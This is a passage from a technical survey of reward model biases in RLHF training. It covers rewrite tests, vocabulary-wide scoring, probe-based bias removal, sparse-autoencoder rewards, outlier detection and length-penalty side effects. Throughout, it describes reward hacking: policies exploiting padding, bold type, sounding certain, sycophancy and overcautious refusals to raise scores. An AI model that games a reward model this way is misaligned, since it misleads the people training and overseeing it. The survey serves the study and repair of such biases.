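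Reber and colleagues checked this method on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, where length should have almost no effect. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. Comparing long and short reviews then showed a growing effect of length, and single rewrites showed a growing effect in the opposite direction. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

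The proof that the method works assumes rewriting's side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has the attribute. If a reward model penalises typing errors more heavily in formal answers, for example, rewriting twice measures the effect of formality in corrected text, which may differ from its effect in the originals. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and do not claim that every rewriter meets them.

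Researchers can also use double rewrites to check whether a fix to a reward model worked. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including its preference for length. Double rewrites suggested that the preference for length had fallen less than a plain comparison implied, and that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

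Someone still has to choose which attributes to test, so He and colleagues train a language model to propose them. This explainer reads a prompt and two answers that the reward model scored differently, and describes in a sentence each behaviour that might account for the difference. A second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. He and colleagues then train the explainer to favour passing descriptions over failing ones.

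On 300 new pairs of answers for each of three reward models, 41% to 48% of the descriptions from a trained 4-billion-parameter explainer passed in both directions, so more than half failed. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training, and 19% to 23% for an older method that uses a fixed list of attributes. About 25% would pass if every rewrite moved the score up or down at random.

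Each test uses a single rewrite, so side effects remain. Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour offers some protection, because a rewriter that improves every text would pass the first test and fail the second. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The weaker answer says confusingly that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score by 2.7 points, but also made the answer clearer and more accurate. In the stronger answer, the rewriter only moved the direct statement to the end, so the 1.3-point fall in its score is better evidence about directness.

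He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral and identified six behaviours that a policy might exploit, including padding, more polished wording and restating the user's context. They added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. A control group of reward models received the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

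| Reward model | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each improvement. General accuracy on another benchmark rose or fell by less than two points. He and colleagues tested the repaired reward models only on benchmarks, which don't show what a policy would exploit next.

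### Making the score depend more on the prompt

A score can be split into three parts:

$$r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt and $b$ only on the answer, while $c$ depends on how well the two fit together. When a policy's answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt, $a$ cancels out. But $a$ still matters when developers pool answers to many prompts to select training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated a baseline for each prompt from separately generated answers and subtracted it from the scores. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

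Xu and colleagues worry that $b$ is too large compared with $c$. Ordinary preference training doesn't prevent this. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that this training only widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, which a network can often do from the answers alone. They split the score into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part, and use the prompt-free part to decide which training examples to prioritise.

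Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward the fit directly. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone. The reconstruction error, $s(x, y)$, is small when the answer reveals what the user asked. Adding this error to the preference loss changes the score that the reward model learns to

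$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r_{\text{old}}(x, y) - k\, s(x, y)$$

A 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The model preferred a long answer that stayed on topic to one that drifted in 64.2% of pairs, up from 50.0%. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a good refusal may reveal little about the harmful request. In best-of-8 sampling, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, with slightly shorter answers.

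Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the network's summary of the prompt and answer into two parts, one that predicts preferences and one that training discourages from predicting them. They compute the score only from the first part. This can filter out features such as length, but it does not specifically require the score to depend on the prompt.

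More dependence on the prompt isn't always an improvement. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored them about 0.24 points higher under white and male prompts, a constant difference that GRPO cancels. The model also scored answers higher under the prompt the policy had written them for. GRPO does not cancel this bonus, so training rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender.

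Lu and colleagues also warn that their method may reward answers that are on topic but wrong. Their decoder's error did not separate chosen answers from rejected ones, since it was lower for the chosen answer in only 48.7% of pairs. Restating the question is one of the easiest ways to make it recoverable from a mathematics answer, and doing so already raised the score of the wrong algebra solution.

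## Inspecting reward models directly: every one-word answer and internal features

The rewriting and deletion tests above start from answers that people or language models wrote, so they miss any strange, high-scoring answer that nobody wrote. Researchers can avoid this limit by scoring every possible very short answer, or by examining the internal values the reward model uses to compute the score.

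### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Many of these tokens are word fragments, emoji or pieces of computer code.

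They did this for ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The table compares two models from the same developer that were trained on the same preference data.

| Base model | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "sonder" 4.22, "HOPE" 4.16 | "Hitler" −9.56, "murderers" −9.50, "ransomware" −9.38 |
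| Llama, 3 billion parameters | "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25, "LIFE" 3.20, "CONNECTION" 2.97 | ".assertFalse" −11.43, "homosexuals" −11.31, "jihadists" −11.06 |

Slurs and words for violence fill most of the Gemma model's lowest ranks, while code fragments fill most of the Llama model's. Christian and colleagues attribute the Gemma pattern to training for harmlessness and the Llama pattern to training for helpfulness. But both models were trained on the same preference data, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

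EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts, provided a human ranking to compare with those of the reward models. Agreement was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way. Between a reward model and the website's users it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so the disagreement among the reward models is a stronger finding than their disagreement with the users.

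### Framing, common words and names for groups of people

Christian and colleagues also used prompts asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is. For "best" and "greatest", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten reward models showed it clearly. They compare this to the way people focus on a holiday's attractions when choosing it and on its drawbacks when cancelling it. They suggest that asking annotators only which answer is better may leave reward models insensitive to differences among harmful answers. The experiment doesn't test this, because it never varied the annotators' question. A good judge might also score words this way, since "sad" and "murderous" are both simply wrong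 answers to a question about the greatest thing.

Code fragments scored badly for both "best" and "worst", while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" scored well for both, so the two sets of scores were not opposites. Answers that score well for both have a high $b(y)$, the part of the earlier three-part split that depends only on the answer. A policy could gain reward on many prompts by giving noncommittal replies like these.

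Common words also tended to score higher. After adjustment for sentiment, the effect was statistically significant in two of the ten reward models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, when the base model learned which words are likely. If so, optimisation counts the same thing twice. Suppose the score includes $k \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that it rises with the probability of the answer under the reference policy. The exponential policy then becomes

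$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + k/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{rest}}(x, y)/\beta}$$

With $k = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.5. If one answer was ten times as likely as another before training and their scores are otherwise equal, it becomes about 32 times as likely afterwards. Training would make the policy's answers less varied even though no annotator asked for that.

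The low scores for words naming groups of people are more troubling. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" scored 2.8 standard deviations below the average token, and "blacks" was equally far below average in the Gemma model. Most tokens make no sense as answers, so these words scored lower than a typical nonsensical answer. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, but its average rank across the reward models was 6,591st.

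Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of harmlessness datasets, which would teach a reward model to penalise the word itself. They did not check the datasets, but one result supports this explanation. When they searched for the lowest-scoring short answers, they found "Jews" both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. If the reward model had learned to associate the group with bad things, it would have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. A penalty on the word could still do harm, because training would favour an evasive answer that doesn't name a group over an accurate one that has to. One-word answers can't show whether the penalty carries over to full sentences.

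### What remains of the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the contrast between "freedom" and "love" using a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). Across 54 prompts, when the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

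The language models underneath differed in the same way, even before anyone had trained them to follow instructions. To measure this, Christian and colleagues rearranged the formula for the exponential policy so that it gives the score that would turn one language model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r_{1 \to 2}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The unmodified formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.8. The adjusted measure drops the constants and multiplies the logarithm by the token's average probability under the two models, which brings the value in this example close to zero. By this measure, the largest change needed to turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was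 to make "Freedom" more likely. Among the tokens that had to become less likely, "Love" needed the second-largest change, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

The difference between the reward models could still have come from either preference training or the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary with each copy. With Skywork's collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a different dataset, the gap nearly disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from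 both after that many.

Both reward models in the earlier table were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and still differed strongly. Their developer used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the base model's preferences.

The result fits the earlier point that comparisons constrain a score only on the kinds of answers that annotators compared. Ordinary preference data rarely includes a comparison between "freedom" and "love", so two reward models with the same target and similar accuracy can order such answers differently because of what their base models learned.

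### Preferences that a policy may never reach

Christian and colleagues expect these inherited preferences to affect policies trained on such scores, but they did not train any policies. Whether a preference affects a policy depends on how often the policy gives the answers it concerns.

In the Gemma model, "felicity" scores 0.19 points more than "Love". Suppose the reference policy answers "Love" 100,000 times as often as "felicity". The exponential policy multiplies the ratio of "felicity" to "Love" by $e^{0.19t}$, so "Love" is still about 15,000 times as common at $t = 10$, and the two become equally common only near $t = 60$. "Sonder" scores slightly less than "Love", so it becomes rarer still relative to "Love" as optimisation gets stronger. Actual training would be even less likely to promote these words, because the policy would almost never sample them.

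The full ranking therefore contains thousands of preferences that would never influence a policy, including every preference between two code fragments. It also leaves out some that matter, such as a preference for length, because every answer is one token long.

The 2025 study searched for longer answers by repeatedly swapping tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. It found that "LOVE" between asterisks, as in the markup for bold type, scored 9.05, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. A chatbot can add bold type to any answer, so bold type is a much better candidate for exploitation than "felicity". But many of the highest-scoring longer strings were ungrammatical. One included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which a policy under an ordinary KL penalty would be unlikely to produce.

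### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues looked inside reward models for the features they suspected. Their method relies on the final hidden state $\phi(x, y)$, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score. They collected pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as a concise and a wordy correct solution to the same problem, and averaged the hidden states for each version. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a difference-of-means probe:

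$$p = \frac{\bar\phi_{+} - \bar\phi_{-}}{\lVert \bar\phi_{+} - \bar\phi_{-} \rVert}$$

The product $p^\top \phi$ measures how far an answer lies along this direction. To remove the feature, they subtracted that component before the last layer computed the score:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \phi - \alpha\,(p^\top \phi)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing remains along the direction, while smaller values remove only part of it. If the last layer is a plain weighted sum with weights $\eta$, the score changes to

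$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(\eta^\top p)\,(p^\top \phi)$$

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the reward model's weights are $\eta = (2, -3)$. Concise correct answers have an average hidden state of $(2, 1)$, and wordy correct ones have an average of $(5, 5)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and scaling it to unit length gives the probe $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $\eta^\top p = -1.2$, which is negative, so this reward model penalises wordiness.

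| Answer | Hidden state | Score before | Position along $p$ | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, correct | (2, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Wordy, correct | (5, 5) | −5.0 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Incorrect | (1, 1.5) | −2.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

Before the correction, the incorrect answer scores higher than the wordy correct one. Afterwards, both correct answers score the same and the incorrect one scores lower. But suppose another incorrect answer has the hidden state $(2.6, 1.8)$, which differs from that of the concise correct answer only along $p$. It originally scored −0.2, less than the concise correct answer, and now the two tie at 3.4. The correction removes everything along $p$, including any information about correctness.

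### Biases that one direction could and could not capture

Fein and colleagues applied this to five reward models: three recent ones from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a long correct one of about 480. The DeBERTa model scored the concise correct answer above the incorrect one no more often than chance, but usually scored the long correct answer above the incorrect one. The newer models that penalise long answers scored the incorrect answer above the long correct one more often than above the concise one. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Removing the direction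 reduced the bias both for and against long answers without lowering accuracy on concise ones.

The sign of a length effect depends on how one measures it. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model was among the models that gave wordier answers lower scores here, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on the varied answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Longer answers there may contain more useful content.

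Hedging had a large effect in all five models. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. A policy could therefore raise its score by sounding certain, whether or not it was right. After the correction, the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers higher on the rest.

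A related test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label the reward model preferred correlated with its own accuracy. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Llama model of the same size, so the Llama model's directions also contained useful information. Removing only half of the component along each direction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

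All five models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28%. The correction reduced this preference in three of them.

It failed on sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues tested as agreement with an answer the user suggested. They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion. The table shows how often the reward model then chose the suggested answer.

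| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

Ideally the columns would read 0% and 100%. If removing a direction for agreement reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it would also reduce agreement with right ones or cause other harm. The same problem arises with the second incorrect answer in the made-up case, where the unwanted feature and the useful signal lie along the same direction.

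A single direction also seems too simple to capture model style. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to an answer, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward scores. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. They argue that no single correction could remove the effect of style, because the style signal mixes with content and varies with the prompt.

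Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% after each correction. Fein and colleagues do not consider a loss of less than five points serious. That threshold is generous, because about five points separate the top five reward models on that leaderboard. The length correction also transferred to best-of-64 selection on new mathematics problems, though accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

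### A score made of sparse features

A probe can find only a feature that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a list of features without being told what they are. It rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few items from a very long list, and training makes the combination as close to the original as possible. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model they call SARM. They trained it on hidden states from halfway through a Llama 3 model, then discarded the later layers and computed the score directly from the feature activations $z_i$:

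$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, z_i(x, y)$$

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the list has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. Each feature contributes its activation times its weight, so the contributions add up exactly to the score.

To interpret each feature, Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activated it and had GPT-4o describe what they had in common. It labelled one positively weighted feature "calculations and programming" and another "ethical considerations". Negatively weighted features included "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice". The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above an ordinary Skywork model's 71.8, so building the score this way did not make it less accurate.

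The feature labels are less certain than the arithmetic. One of the three texts printed for the feature labelled "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that offers further help. If such lines activate the feature, a policy could raise its score by ending every answer with one. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant, which raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and left other scores nearly unchanged. This confirms that the feature is active mainly on those safe answers. But the formula guarantees that changing a feature's weight affects only the answers where it is active, so the test doesn't show whether the feature represents safety or something else, such as the usual wording of a refusal.

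Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give a detailed warning about such labels in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's hidden states for these solutions. A subset of its features separated the two groups almost perfectly, which could suggest that these features track good reasoning.

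Simpler differences explained much of the separation. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% boxed a final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also much longer, and all of them closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues trained a classifier on just these three properties, and it ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used the words of the solutions, without access to hidden states, reached 83%. An existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all, and Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their own autoencoder had fitted this particular dataset. A feature that seems to track reasoning may therefore track whether the solution is complete.

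They applied their autoencoder to a language model, not a reward model, and ran each experiment only once. But the same doubt applies to SARM's "calculations and programming" feature, because two of the three texts printed for it end with a boxed answer. A counterfactual rewrite that removed the box but kept the calculation could test whether the feature responds to the box.

### Present, affecting the score, or exploited

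A feature is present in a reward model if one can read it from the hidden state. Hidden states come from a language model that has learned much about text, so they will contain many features that don't affect the score. In Fein and colleagues' formula, if $\eta^\top p$ is zero, removing the feature leaves every score unchanged, even if $p^\top \phi$ varies widely between answers.

Determining whether a feature affects the score requires a test on the score itself. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds when the prompt and the other labelled features stay the same. Between an earlier reward model trained only on other datasets and a later version trained on this one, the estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09,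 while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Like the earlier comparisons of long and short answers, these estimates can attribute one feature's effect to another, so removing a direction or rewriting an answer is a more direct test.

Exploitation also depends on the policy. With a score like SARM's, one could measure it exactly, because the rise in the average score is the sum of each feature's weight times its drift, the change in its average activation. The following activations are made up:

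| Feature | Weight | Average activation before | After | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in French | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Insult | −2.0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Correct answer | 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.030 |
| Offer of further help | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.350 |

All four features are present, and all but the first affect the score. Insults have the largest weight, but the policy hardly ever used them, so removing them adds almost nothing to the score. The offer of further help accounts for more than 90% of the rise in the score. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments score fixed sets of answers, so they don't show which of SARM's features a policy would exploit.

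### Outliers as a warning sign

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did examine the answers of optimised policies. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a short code $S$ before computing the score. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ the annotator's choice, training aims to maximise

$$I(S; Y) - \lambda\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

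where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards codes that predict the choice, and the second penalises them for retaining anything else about the text.

Miao and colleagues then measured how unusual each optimised answer's code $s$ is compared with the codes of the reference policy's answers, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

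$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

This Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. An answer counted as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference answers should lie as far out. During training with an ordinary reward model supplying the score, the share of outliers in InfoRM's code stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labelled answers as hacked if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive, and most of these answers were outliers. This held across four language models and fifteen datasets. In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, however, outliers did not reliably match hacked answers, so developers can't simply apply the same test to a reward model they already have.

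Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of outliers to decide when to stop training. They also subtracted the distance from the score during training, which further reduced the number of hacked answers. But distance measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad it is. Suppose the code consisted of the two features in the earlier example, quality with a standard deviation of 0.2 and length with a standard deviation of 200 words. An answer 200 words longer than average would have a distance of 1, while one whose quality was 1 point above average would have a distance of 5 and count as an outlier.

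In that example, the share of outliers rises from 1% at the start to about 2% where the true reward peaks, and to about 8% where the true reward has fallen back to its starting level. The share would rise by the same amount if users welcomed every extra word.

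## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a length penalty from its score. But correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure onto another feature, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by penalising length while training a small language model. Its answers became shorter, but it got more factual questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers.

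### The experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta, and the score came from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. Lamparth and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback, a public collection of general prompts. If an answer has $n$ tokens, the corrected score is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, \frac{n}{100}$$

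They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting the penalty for 100 extra tokens was eight points. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds.

They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The policy had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the guess with the known answer. They also asked each policy 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which it answered with a single letter.

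| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of ordinary answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, which shows that the penalty caused the later changes.

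Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence contributed only 0.04 of that increase. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain because there were only four seeds, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At $\lambda = 4$, the changes in confidence and accuracy are too small to distinguish from noise.

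### Why a length penalty might raise confidence

Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence with two earlier findings. Language models often write more when they are unsure, because they add qualifications. Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" therefore uses fewer tokens and raises the reward model's score.

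The covariance identity suggests that the first finding could be enough. For stated confidence $c$,

$$\text{Cov}(c, r_{\text{new}}) = \text{Cov}(c, r) - \frac{\lambda}{100}\, \text{Cov}(c, n)$$

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, and subtracting it raises confidence even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. They suggest comparing answers of equal length that the optimised policy gives to the same prompt, to see whether the more confident ones score higher.

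### Did shorter answers leave less room for reasoning?

A simpler explanation, that the penalty took away words the policy needed to work out its answers, is unlikely given the test format. On TriviaQA, the policy had to give a guess and a probability in one reply, without a separate reasoning step, and a trivia answer needs far fewer than 170 tokens. MMLU left even less room for reasoning, and accuracy there did not fall.

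This doesn't rule out the explanation, because Lamparth and colleagues don't report the length of the TriviaQA replies. The unpenalised policies may have recalled some relevant facts before guessing, while the penalised ones guessed immediately. Letting both kinds of policy reason at equal length before answering would test this. The stable MMLU result also doesn't show that the policy kept all its knowledge, since recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

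The policy may also have declined to answer more often, which Lamparth and colleagues did not measure. They think more refusals are unlikely, partly because the judge compared guesses with known answers. But a refusal wouldn't match the known answer either, so it would also lower accuracy.

This is worth checking because, at $\lambda = 8$, the reported expected calibration error is 0.41, while the overall gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.43. The calibration error is the average gap across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap if all the figures come from the same answers. The difference is too large for rounding to explain. Some replies may have contained no readable probability and counted only towards accuracy.

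The experiment is good evidence that the length penalty made this policy less accurate on open-ended factual questions. It is weaker evidence that optimisation pressure moved to confidence, because confidence rose only slightly and nobody measured how the reward model scored confidence.

Other experiments with length penalties had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues in which three language models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, partly because they became overcautious and refused requests. Miao and colleagues did not measure whether unpenalised models refused as often. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes experiments on two other models, trained on mathematics with a penalty on the length of their written reasoning. The models took some shortcuts, but the experimenters found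 none of the side effects too concerning. On one test, the reasoning became more faithful.

### Linear reliance on two sets of answers

To study corrections in general, Lamparth and colleagues use linear reliance, the regression coefficients introduced earlier, to measure how much a score depends on each feature. These coefficients depend on the score, the listed features and the set of answers together. The paper defines a correction as any change to the score that brings one coefficient closer to zero on the audit distribution. The simplest correction subtracts the feature multiplied by its coefficient from the score.

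The following made-up score depends on extra length $l$, in hundreds of words beyond a short answer, and on confidence $c$, which is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one:

$$r = 3l - l^2 + c$$

Some extra length raises this score, but too much lowers it. Suppose the audit set contains only short answers and answers with 100 extra words, while a second set contains short answers and answers with 400 extra words.

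| Answer | Score in the audit set ($l$ = 0 or 1) | Score in the second set ($l$ = 0 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Short, hedged | 0 | 0 |
| Short, confident | 1 | 1 |
| Long, hedged | 2 | −4 |
| Long, confident | 3 | −3 |

On the audit set, $2l + c$ fits every score exactly, so the coefficients are 2 for length and 1 for confidence. On the second set, $-l + c$ fits every score exactly, so the coefficient for length is −1. If a developer corrects the score by subtracting $2l$, length no longer affects any score in the audit set. In the second set, however, its coefficient changes from −1 to −3, which triples the length bias.

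The coefficients also depend on which features the developer lists. Suppose the audit set contained only the short, hedged answer and the long, confident one. A fit with length alone would give length a coefficient of 3, because that coefficient would also include the effect of confidence on the score.

The curved length term causes the difference between the two sets. If a score is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features, the fit recovers the same weights on any set of answers where those features vary separately. Neural reward models are not weighted sums of a few named features, so developers can expect the coefficients to change between sets of answers.

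### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised for the original score with the one optimised for the corrected score, starting from the same reference policy and using the same $\beta$. The label depends on whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targeted changed.

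| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward in their experiment and classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution. This label depends on a 0.04 rise in stated confidence. If confidence had not changed, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection.

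The labels also cover more than the word "substitution" suggests, because they apply to any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. If a length penalty also made pointless bullet points rarer and left the true reward unchanged, the result would count as neutral substitution. To tell whether one bias has replaced another, a developer has to check whether each feature increased or decreased.

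The outcome can also depend on the audit set used to fit the correction. In one simulation with a squared term, like the one above, Lamparth and colleagues kept the reward model and reference policy the same and changed only the average of the targeted feature in the audit set. The correction raised the true reward by 0.14 with one average and lowered it by 0.10 with another.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the outcome

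Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on the audit distribution alone can always distinguish between successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the test uses the true reward of every answer in the audit set.

The proof constructs four cases with the same answers, scores and true rewards on the audit set, so every test on that set gives the same result in all four. Each answer has three features (length, confidence and quality), which are independent and normally distributed on the audit set. The true reward is quality alone. The score is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length from it.

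The cases differ only in the reference policy, where length correlates with the other two features in different ways. By the covariance identity, removing length from the score changes another feature's average by $-1/\beta$ times its covariance with length. With $\beta = 1$ and all variances equal to 1, the results are:

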